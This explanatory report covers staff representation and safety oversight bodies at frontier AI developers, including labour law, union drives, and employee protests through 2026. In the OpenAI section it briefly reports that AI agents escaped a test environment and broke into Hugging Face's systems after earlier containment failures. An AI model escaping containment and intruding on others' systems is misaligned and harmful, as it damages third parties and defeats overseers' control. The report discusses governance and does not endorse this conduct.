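# Employee representation and oversight roles at frontier AI developers

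## What an employee representative is, and which AI developers have one

An employee representative is a person who speaks or acts for staff in dealings with their employer, whatever their job title. Examples include a shop steward who takes a pay complaint to a manager and an assembly worker who sits on the board of a German carmaker. Employee representatives are common in much of Europe but rare in American technology companies. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7% in computing and mathematical jobs, against 10% elsewhere.

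Employee representation has recently become an issue at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their staff have signed petitions or resigned over safety, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. These employees want a say in whether a model is safe to train or release, or whether a military may use it, and pay is seldom their main complaint.

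The companies already have oversight roles, which are posts or committees whose job is to check some of those decisions. These roles need not represent staff. A safety committee can have the power to stop a product launch even if no employee voted for its members, and an elected union official may have no right to see the product's test results. As of December 2026, no public source shows any of the five companies holding a staff election for an oversight role. The closest thing to elected representation is a pending union vote at Google DeepMind's London office.

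### Six kinds of role

It helps to ask who chooses the person in any such role and whom that person answers to. Job titles are a poor guide because companies use words like "council" and "representative" loosely.

Union members choose a **union representative**, by election or under the union's own rules, and the representative answers to them. Without recognition, an employer can ignore a union however many staff join it. Recognition means that the employer agrees, or is legally required, to bargain with the union for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit, which includes people who never joined. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, has members among Google's American staff, but Google does not bargain with it for that workforce as a whole.

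An **elected staff council** represents everyone in the workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. The best-known example is the German works council. German law lets staff elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, requires the employer to pay its costs, and gives it the right to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. Its members answer to the workforce, and management cannot choose them.

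In Britain, staff may choose **elected safety representatives** where no recognised union has appointed its own. The employer must consult them about health and safety at work, which includes chemicals, machinery, fire exits and stress. The title is misleading at an AI developer because the role does not cover risks such as a language model helping somebody attack a power grid. A company that used the title for AI safety would have to write the duties from scratch.

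A **worker director** is a full voting member of a company's board, chosen by or from among its employees. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Directors owe their legal duty to the company, so a worker director chosen by staff may still have to vote against what staff want, and cannot freely share confidential papers with them.

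A **board observer** attends board meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. Investors often negotiate an observer seat when they invest in a private company, and the observer then answers to them. Staff could in principle hold a seat on the same terms.

The last type is the **safety officer or committee** that management or the board appoints. Its members answer to the people who appointed them, who can usually remove them. Nearly all oversight roles at frontier AI developers are of this type. They can have real power over a model, more than a union would normally get, but they have no mandate from the staff who see the risks up close.

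### The American law in outline

Most of these companies are American, so the most important law is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935. It gives most private-sector employees the right to form or join a union, to bargain with their employer through it, and to act together over their working conditions even where no union exists. Lawyers call acting together in this way "concerted activity", and it includes two engineers jointly asking for shorter night shifts. The Act doesn't cover supervisors or independent contractors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. That may leave a fair number of senior researchers without these rights.

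The National Labor Relations Board (the Board) is the federal agency that applies the Act and runs union elections. If at least 30% of the employees in a proposed group sign in support of an election, the Board's regional office can hold a secret ballot. A union that wins a majority of the votes cast becomes the only body entitled to bargain for the whole group. The employer must then negotiate with the union in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but it does not have to agree to the union's proposals.

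The Board's other job is to decide charges of unfair labor practices, the Act's term for conduct it forbids to employers and unions. Firing someone for organising is the standard example. The employee or the union files a charge at a regional office, whose staff investigate it. If they find merit in the charge and the two sides do not settle, lawyers under the Board's general counsel prosecute the case before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the Board's members in Washington, and then to a federal court. The Board has five members at full strength, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It can order the company to reinstate the employee and make up the lost pay, but it cannot impose a fine as punishment.

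The NLRA does not give staff a seat on the board of directors or a vote on who chairs a safety committee. A company may choose to offer them similar rights, but the Act's ban on employer domination forbids it to create or control a body that deals with the company over working conditions on employees' behalf.

### What the five companies have

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their oversight bodies. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compared the two companies on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, revealed another body at OpenAI. The table is current as of December 2026, but its entries for Anthropic's safety officer, DeepMind's internal councils, Meta and xAI rely on what those companies published in 2024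 and 2025, and their arrangements may have changed since. "None found" means that no public account of a staff vote was found, though the company may still hold one.

| Company | Body | Who appoints | Powers | Do staff vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit | Can require safety changes, up to halting a model's release (Stokel-Walker) | None found |
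| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Assesses risks and recommends safeguards; the chief executive or a stand-in decides (Stokel-Walker) | None found |
| OpenAI | Mission Advisory Council | No public account found | "Oversight responsibility", according to Korbak and colleagues; nothing more found | Not known |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders helped select the first trustees; trustees choose their successors | Appoints and removes four of seven directors (Stokel-Walker) | None found |
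| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Runs the company's safety policy and approves training and release decisions under it | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | Management | Internal review and advice | None found |
| Google DeepMind (London) | Two unions, CWU and Unite, seeking recognition | Union members, under union rules | No bargaining rights yet | Recognition ballot expected (Steinhorn); no date or result found |
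| Meta | Management review under its safety framework | Management | Decides whether a model's risks are acceptable | None found |
| xAI | Staff whom the company names as owners of particular risks | Management | Reduce the risks assigned to them | None found |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares and, as Stokel-Walker reports, can appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Under the California agreement, the committee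 can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

That is a strong power on paper, and the committee has used it at least a little. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models these were, or what worried the committee.

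The same campaigners doubt that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the business. OpenAI also has not said what counts as a "safety and security" matter, which determines how far the committee's powers extend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures that led up to the incident. These complaints come from an opponent, but most are about missing information, and OpenAI could answer those by publishing it.

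Another worry was that the same people sat on both boards. When the campaigners wrote, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business, though the restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

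Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and called those numbers subjective. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He is a board observer with a technical background and a record of saying uncomfortable things, and he sits on the committee that can stop a release. Staff may well be glad to have him, but they did not choose him and he has no duty to report to them.

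The Safety Advisory Group sits lower down, and management appoints its members from inside the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, the group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. Not For Private Gain points out that a second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, omits the passages that make the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The older framework remains in force, but it is breaking the newer policy that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety law, so the group's role rests on the document with less legal force.

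Almost nothing is publicly known about the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to it and the two bodies just described, and told all three that they "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". No other public page that mentions the council has turned up, so its membership, powers and selection process are unknown. It could be a staff body, a panel of outsiders or a group of executives. The three researchers had worked on safety at the company until about a week earlier and presumably knew whom they were writing to. They also wrote as though everyone on the email thread understood how unusual the Hugging Face investigation had been, which hints that the council's members follow the company's affairs closely. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a panel of outside researchers who advise on users' mental health, but nothing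 public connects that panel with the Mission Advisory Council.

**Anthropic.** Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Unusually, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust appoints and can remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the election of the other three directors. Staff who own shares can vote as shareholders, but they could not outvote the founders on these matters even if every outside investor sided with them.

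The trust's independence depends largely on who sits on it. The founders helped select the first trustees, and under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was a gamble on the character of five people. He also said he had seen nothing in the company's documents that expressly required management to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The trust's power is therefore indirect. It can change who sits on the board, and the board can replace the managers, but a model might be released before either happened.

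Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is much more closely involved in those releases. The officer is a staff member whom the company designates to run its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models. In the 2024 version, the officer approves training and release decisions under the policy, receives staff reports (including anonymous ones) that the company has broken it, and must tell the board about serious breaches. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, took the post that year. Staff can bring complaints to the officer but don't choose who holds the post, and a founder is among the employees least able to act as their independent representative.

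Less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind has described two internal councils made up of its own senior people. One reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the other focuses on the dangers of human-level AI. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision about a risky model to management. xAI's 2025 framework mentions naming individuals to be responsible for particular risks.

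Google and Meta have also signed access agreements with Prospect, a British union. These let Prospect hold meetings and recruit, but neither company has agreed to bargain with it. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reported in November that Prospect may now speak to Google's employees across the UK about the benefits of joining. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a report in the Guardian, the deal covers about 7,000 people and excludes DeepMind. The same article reports that Meta, which has about 5,000 employees in the UK, had made a similar deal earlier. Google said that it signed to comply with new British employment law and that it already talks to internal groups of employee representatives. It did not say how those representatives are chosen, so this isn't evidence that staff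 elect them.

### The union drive at DeepMind in London

The campaign at DeepMind is for union recognition, which is much more than access. *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application concerning Google UK by the same two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. It was published by the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent British body that can compel an employer to recognise a union. Google still had no recognised union in its UK business the following spring.

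In early May 2026 the unions wrote to Google asking it to recognise them voluntarily for DeepMind's London staff, at least 1,000 people. The 98% vote in favour that news reports emphasised was a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The figure therefore measures opinion among people who had already joined a union, and is very weak evidence of what the rest of the office thinks.

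Google had ten working days to answer the unions' request for recognition, and it declined. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the company offered instead to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend by agreement. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that a formal ballot was then expected before the end of the year.

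On 1 December, Steinhorn described the ballot as upcoming in a newsletter sympathetic to organised labour, and said the union would represent 1,200 employees. The organisers hoped that more than half the office would vote. Her account of the mood inside reflects the campaign's view, because she relied on two anonymous employees and on Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had backed the drive before she resigned. No ballot date or official decision has turned up, and DeepMind's London staff do not yet have a recognised union.

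A win would give them union representatives, but it is much less certain that they would gain any voice on safety or ethics. The organisers' demands include an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, an independent ethics oversight body, and a right, written into a collective agreement, for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. But the unions formally requested bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC understood business strategy and corporate governance to be out of scope. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind now argues much the same, that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes or which technologies they work on. If that view holds, Google would have to agree to the ethics body voluntarily or under pressure from a well-supported union outside formal bargaining. The organisers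 think they can exert plenty of pressure, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company fears losing them.

Nothing comparable is on record at the American companies. One of the DeepMind employees, speaking anonymously, told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were becoming more open to organising, partly out of concern about corporate governance that would centralise power. But this employee was describing another company, and no public source shows a union petition or a staff council at Anthropic.

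## What staff have achieved without elected representatives

Staff at AI developers have won some large concessions without elected representatives. Google gave up a military contract after an employee petition in 2018, and in 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI helped force its board to reinstate the chief executive it had just fired. If informal pressure works that well, a formal role may not be worth the trouble. The five episodes in the table are among the best-known tests of that idea, but they make informal pressure look more effective than it is, because newspapers rarely report protests that management quietly ignored.

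| Episode | What staff wanted | How many took part | Source of leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract and a ban on building warfare technology | About 4,000, roughly 5% of staff | Bad publicity and a few resignations | Google let the contract lapse and renounced AI weapons, then dropped that pledge in 2025 |
| Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI, November 2023 | The return of Altman and Greg Brockman | More than 730, about 95% of staff | A joint threat to leave for Microsoft | Altman back after five days |
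| "Pacing the Frontier", several companies, July 2026 | Restraint in the speed of frontier development | More than 1,000, of whom 394 at OpenAI; share of all staff unknown | Publicity, and the signatories' value to their employers | Company promises in September; the petition's part in them is uncertain |
| Brockman's political donations, OpenAI, 2026 | Distance between OpenAI and a political fund | No count found | Complaints to senior managers from staff who are hard to replace | A company statement in June; no second $25 million from Brockman |
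| Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic, September 2026 | Better safety practices | One, with public support from several colleagues | Publicity and the loss of a researcher | Wide attention; no concession found |

### Five protests and their results

Google was supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, out of some 85,000 at Google's parent company, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within days it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

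In 2018, a petition signed by one in twenty Google employees was enough to get the company not to renew a military contract and to pledge not to build AI for weapons, though it helped that the contract was tiny beside Google's revenue. Google deleted the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Union organisers at DeepMind in London are now demanding much of what the 2018 signatories thought they had won.

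The OpenAI letter of November 2023 was on a much larger scale. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman on a Friday and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman quit the same day. On the Monday, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that they would lead a new AI lab there. Staff then circulated a letter telling the directors that they were "not capable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Neuron Makers, an unsigned online chronology. *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (Catacora, 2023) reported that more than 730 employees threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them. Neuron Makers puts the workforce at about 770, which is consistent with the 95% of staff given in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

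Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, also signed the staff letter. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, offered an independent investigation and more talks with staff, but Fortune (2023) doubted this would do much to calm them. The board restored Altman five days after firing him, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

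A lot of money was also at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which staff could sell their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Thrive Capital, which was due to lead the purchase, was among the investors that pressed the board to reverse its decision, according to Neuron Makers. A mass departure would presumably have wrecked the sale. The signatures don't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, out of fear for the company, for the payout, or because colleagues were watching.

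Brockman, whom the 2023 letter helped to bring back, was the target of the next campaign at OpenAI. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The fund said they would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

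At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify how the company and the fund were related, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the subject on 1 June. In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. His message did not become public until 30 September, when the New York Times published it.

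That message is fairly good evidence that staff mattered, since Brockman was writing to them and cited their distraction as a concern. But the fund had expected the second donation in the first quarter of the year, and it had not arrived when staff met Lehane in May, so Brockman may already have had doubts. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, attributed the reversal to progressives' efforts to make the fund toxic, in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which a group of OpenAI employees had pledged more than $200,000, credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

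The victory was also small in practice. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and, as Stan notes, took $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman said only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

Staff had even less influence over the blog post, because they could not check it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy that OpenAI had published it, and another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. Transformer then reported that Lehane had advised on setting the fund up, and that the head of its sister organisation, Nathan Leamer, had named OpenAI as one of his funders in May. The fund denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. The matter is difficult partly because Brockman gave in a "personal capacity". The New York Times reporter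 Teddy Schleifer, quoted in Obsolete, observed that a company can disown or claim such a gift as convenient. Employees in a meeting could only ask, whereas a representative with a right to see internal documents might have been able to settle the question.

The other two episodes of 2026 dealt with safety more directly, and their results are harder to assess. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October counted 394 signatories at the company, a large group but a clear minority of its several thousand employees. In September the companies made commitments on the same theme, including a promise to bring in independent evaluators. The petition may have helped to produce these commitments, but so may the Hugging Face break-in and the other safety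 incidents of the summer. Curi's sources say that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable.

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, which took courage because they could have lost their jobs. Curi calls this a remarkable show of solidarity. But no public account links a change at Anthropic to his departure. Resigning also gives up leverage, because someone who has left cannot threaten to leave over the next decision.

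### Why companies give way

The usual explanation is that a frontier developer depends on specialists who can improve its models, and the best ones are scarce. If one leaves, the company loses months of work and a competitor probably gains a researcher. The researcher risks much less, because another developer will be keen to hire them. According to Curi, competition for these people drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

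Recruitment also matters. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. He adds that many people there want to do the right thing anyway. Wiblin advocates this kind of pressure, so his view of its record as "pretty remarkable" deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible and would explain why management sometimes acts before anyone has threatened to quit.

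Researchers have used this leverage on more than donations. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company did recently back a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

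In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers in California, who protect the premises of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce, authorised a strike through their union. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). A contractor can replace one guard fairly easily, so guards need numbers and a union to get a hearing, whereas a dozen leading researchers can probably get one by asking.

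This leverage has serious limits, most obviously its dependence on timing. The 2023 threat was credible largely because Microsoft had announced its new lab that same morning and almost the entire staff cared about the same question at once. An ordinary safety dispute, over whether a test was thorough enough or a deadline too tight, will rarely produce either condition. The leverage may also be short-lived if AI systems take over much of the researchers' work.

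It also favours the best-paid staff. A recruiter or a junior policy analyst may notice something important, but the company can replace them. Even among researchers, those whose skills improve the models have the most influence, and they may not know the most about the risks. The agenda therefore depends on what a few highly valued employees happen to care about.

Finally, a concession won this way does not bind the company. Google could drop its weapons pledge because it had promised the signatories nothing enforceable and had no staff body whose consent it needed. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, in the same week that the press reported Brockman's retreat. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the staff's earlier success had given them no procedure they could use in the case.

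### The case for a standing organisation

Safety-conscious employees have argued over whether to resign in protest or stay and fight. In a November 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, reported that those who meant to stay were increasingly interested in labor organisation. He named one existing group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports interested employees and is looking into other models for doing more. He did not describe its size, its leaders or how it chooses them.

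Alexander proposes something much looser than a recognised union. He thinks two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would have made a start, and they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He thinks American law would give such a group some protection, though he admits that parts of his plan are legally borderline. He relies far more on the researchers' scarcity. He argues that a company that could legally fire a dozen striking researchers would still hesitate, because it could hardly replace them and the firings would make national news.

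Alexander's best argument for an organisation, even if researchers' influence comes mostly from their scarcity, is that it would still exist once the excitement had passed. It could hold companies to the promises they made in September, for instance by demanding that the independent evaluators have the same access as employees by a fixed date. It could also press for regular information about how much computing power goes to each kind of work and how fast AI systems are speeding up AI research. If a company accused someone of a leak, the organisation could ask to see the grounds.

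He also argues that executives should want this. A chief executive who promises to behave well under pressure is hard to believe, because nobody inside the company can enforce the promise. If organised staff could investigate a breach and make trouble over it, outsiders would have more reason to believe the promise. The argument is good, but two people with a sign would not be enough, because it requires a body that can find out what the company is doing and that management cannot quietly disband.

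Alexander's most ambitious idea is that staff groups at competing companies could coordinate their refusals. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that passes its working repeatedly through the same layers and whose reasoning may be harder for people to monitor. Management might say that Anthropic would otherwise build one first. The OpenAI group could then ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups refused to build one, neither company would need to fear that the other would. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still go ahead, but he hopes that the rest of the industry, or a government, could build on such an agreement.

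The plan would be hard to carry out because both groups would need enough members for a strike to be disruptive, and each would have to trust what the other said about secret research. Neither group exists yet in anything like that form. But a petition cannot produce this kind of coordination between companies, because its signatories have no one with authority to negotiate for them. The need for such coordination is therefore one of the stronger reasons for some kind of standing representation.

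Alexander wants staff to act soon because he thinks AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. For those who would rather leave or expose wrongdoing, he recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice, and notes that employees can threaten to quit over a specific demand before quitting. He wrote the essay after talking to the organisers and vouches for them, so it partly serves to recruit staff. He does not expect the groups to seek official status through a majority vote of staff. He argues for organising but leaves open whether anyone should elect the organisers.

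Academics and trade unionists have been working on more formal arrangements for worker voice. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's flotation, the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford and the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School convened an invitation-only conference at the Palace of Westminster on governance and worker voice inside frontier AI developers. Its programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, lists Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, as host. The conference had 100 places for policymakers, staff of AI developers, unions and scholars.

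The four sessions had the theme "From code to boardroom". Speakers included John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, and Christopher Knutsen, a former research programme manager at DeepMind. Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI was due to speak in the last session. The day was to end with a public pledge, with Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister and second deputy prime minister, as the speaker. No text of the pledge or report of who adopted it has turned up, so it is unknown whether any developer agreed to anything. The conference shows that the idea of worker voice at AI companies has reached people with some political influence, but an invited audience cannot speak for the companies' staff.

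### The case against

The 2023 letter is the hardest episode to reconcile with the assumption that giving staff more power will make AI safer. OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to put the organisation's mission above its commercial interests, and firing Altman, the chief executive, was the strongest action it could take. Staff reversed the decision in less than a week. The directors had complained about Altman's candour without citing a particular safety dispute, and they explained themselves badly, so the staff may have been right. But most signatories cannot have known whether the board had good grounds. Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought OpenAI could not return to what it had been, even if Altman's internal rivals, including Sutskever, wanted it to. Future OpenAI directors will know that staff may overturn a decision to fire the chief executive.

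Electing a staff representative would not have helped in the week after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, because a candidate who promised to bring him back would have won by a wide margin. Many employees hold shares, which gives them a reason to want fast growth and early releases, and their representative would answer to them. A staff body is therefore a poor substitute for an independent safety committee, and staff should probably not be able to remove such a committee's members just because they dislike a decision.

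A second objection is that the researchers who speak up may not speak for their colleagues. Curi describes a "small cadre" of elite scientists. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported state AI safety laws, and to groups backing him, while Brockman wanted him to lose. At Anthropic, employees and executives were backing the same side. But people who can make large political donations are not a cross-section of the staff. Most OpenAI employees also did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some presumably disagreed with it, and others may have been afraid or busy, or may never have seen it.

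This objection applies more to informal pressure than to elected representatives. A secret ballot with a decent turnout would show how much support the outspoken researchers have, and it would give an engineer who never posts on social media the same vote as a prominent colleague who posts every day. Safety campaigners might not like the result. A group of the kind Alexander proposes would not solve this problem, since its founders would have no better mandate than the people who organise petitions now.

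Government officials complained to Curi that AI companies had become inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer acted as a leader on policy. A White House official, by contrast, called the company an incredible partner. The critics are anonymous, and some may simply dislike the direction researchers have pushed the companies. It is also not obviously wrong for a company to change its position because its own scientists persuaded it to.

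Still, the officials have a point about reliability. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike, whether with the administration, with each other or internationally, will also have to be acceptable to their top scientists. At present a government has nobody to ask in advance whether the scientists would accept a deal. An elected representative could make deals less reliable by adding another party with objections. But a representative could also consult staff beforehand and tell both sides what staff would accept, which no informal group has the authority to do.

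## Deciding what powers and information the role carries

Even a representative backed by every colleague may learn only what management chooses to reveal, so the role's legal powers matter at least as much as its mandate. The weakest model in labour law requires management to tell the representative about a decision, while stronger ones require it to consult the representative first, open its records or obtain consent. A board seat is usually considered the strongest, although one director among seven has less power to block decisions than a German works council.

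### Being told and being consulted

The EU's AI Act, for example, gives works councils only a right to be informed. An employer must tell the works council before it puts a high-risk AI system into use in the workplace, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It covers only the AI that a company uses in its own workplace, so a developer about to sell a dangerous model to the public would not have to notify its staff under this rule.

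German law gives a broader right to information about business plans. The *Works Constitution Act*, which governs works councils, requires a finance committee in any company with more than 100 permanent employees. Management must inform the committee "in full and in good time" about matters such as investment programmes and new working methods, and the committee reports to the works council. But management can withhold information that would put trade secrets at risk. At an AI developer, that exception could cover most of the relevant documents, since an unreleased model's abilities are almost always commercially sensitive.

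Consultation means management must ask for the representative's views while it can still change its mind. Britain has two sets of rules requiring this for workplace health and safety. *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* apply where a recognised union has appointed representatives, and *The Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996* cover employees without such representatives. Both require employers to consult in good time about measures that may substantially affect health and safety and about the safety consequences of new technology, including at the planning stage.

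A serious weakness of the 1996 rules is that the employer may choose between consulting elected representatives and consulting staff directly. An employer that finds the representatives difficult to deal with can switch to direct consultation by telling everyone. Staff at an AI developer should avoid copying this, because representatives have very little reason to challenge management if it can bypass them at will.

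Employers can also ask for advice and then ignore it. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews the company's content moderation, has addressed this problem by demanding that Meta respond. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) say that Meta must obey the board's rulings on whether a post stays up, while its broader recommendations are advisory. They want AI companies to set up similar independent bodies and respond publicly to both rulings and recommendations. The Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the board, and that figure could include many recommendations that Meta adopted only to a small extent. Still, a public reply takes little effort and makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore the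 advice.

### Inspecting and investigating

A representative with inspection rights can look into a subject before management raises it. Under the 1977 British regulations, union-appointed safety representatives can investigate potential hazards whether or not a colleague has complained. They can inspect the workplace every three months on written notice, and sooner if conditions change substantially or the regulator publishes new information about a hazard. They can also inspect after a serious accident or a "dangerous occurrence". The employer must give them facilities for independent investigation and private conversations with staff, though a manager may be present during the inspection.

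They can also copy safety documents that the law requires the employer to keep, and ask for other information they need to do the job. The employer can refuse on grounds such as national security, personal privacy and pending litigation. One exception that would be particularly useful at an AI developer covers information whose release would substantially injure the business "for reasons other than its effect on health, safety or welfare". On a natural reading, this lets an employer protect a secret manufacturing process but not hide a bad test result merely because the danger it reveals would embarrass the company.

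These representatives get paid time off for the work and for training. The regulations give them functions but no duty to perform them, so missing a hazard does not in itself make a representative liable for it. Any two of them can require the employer to set up a safety committee within three months.

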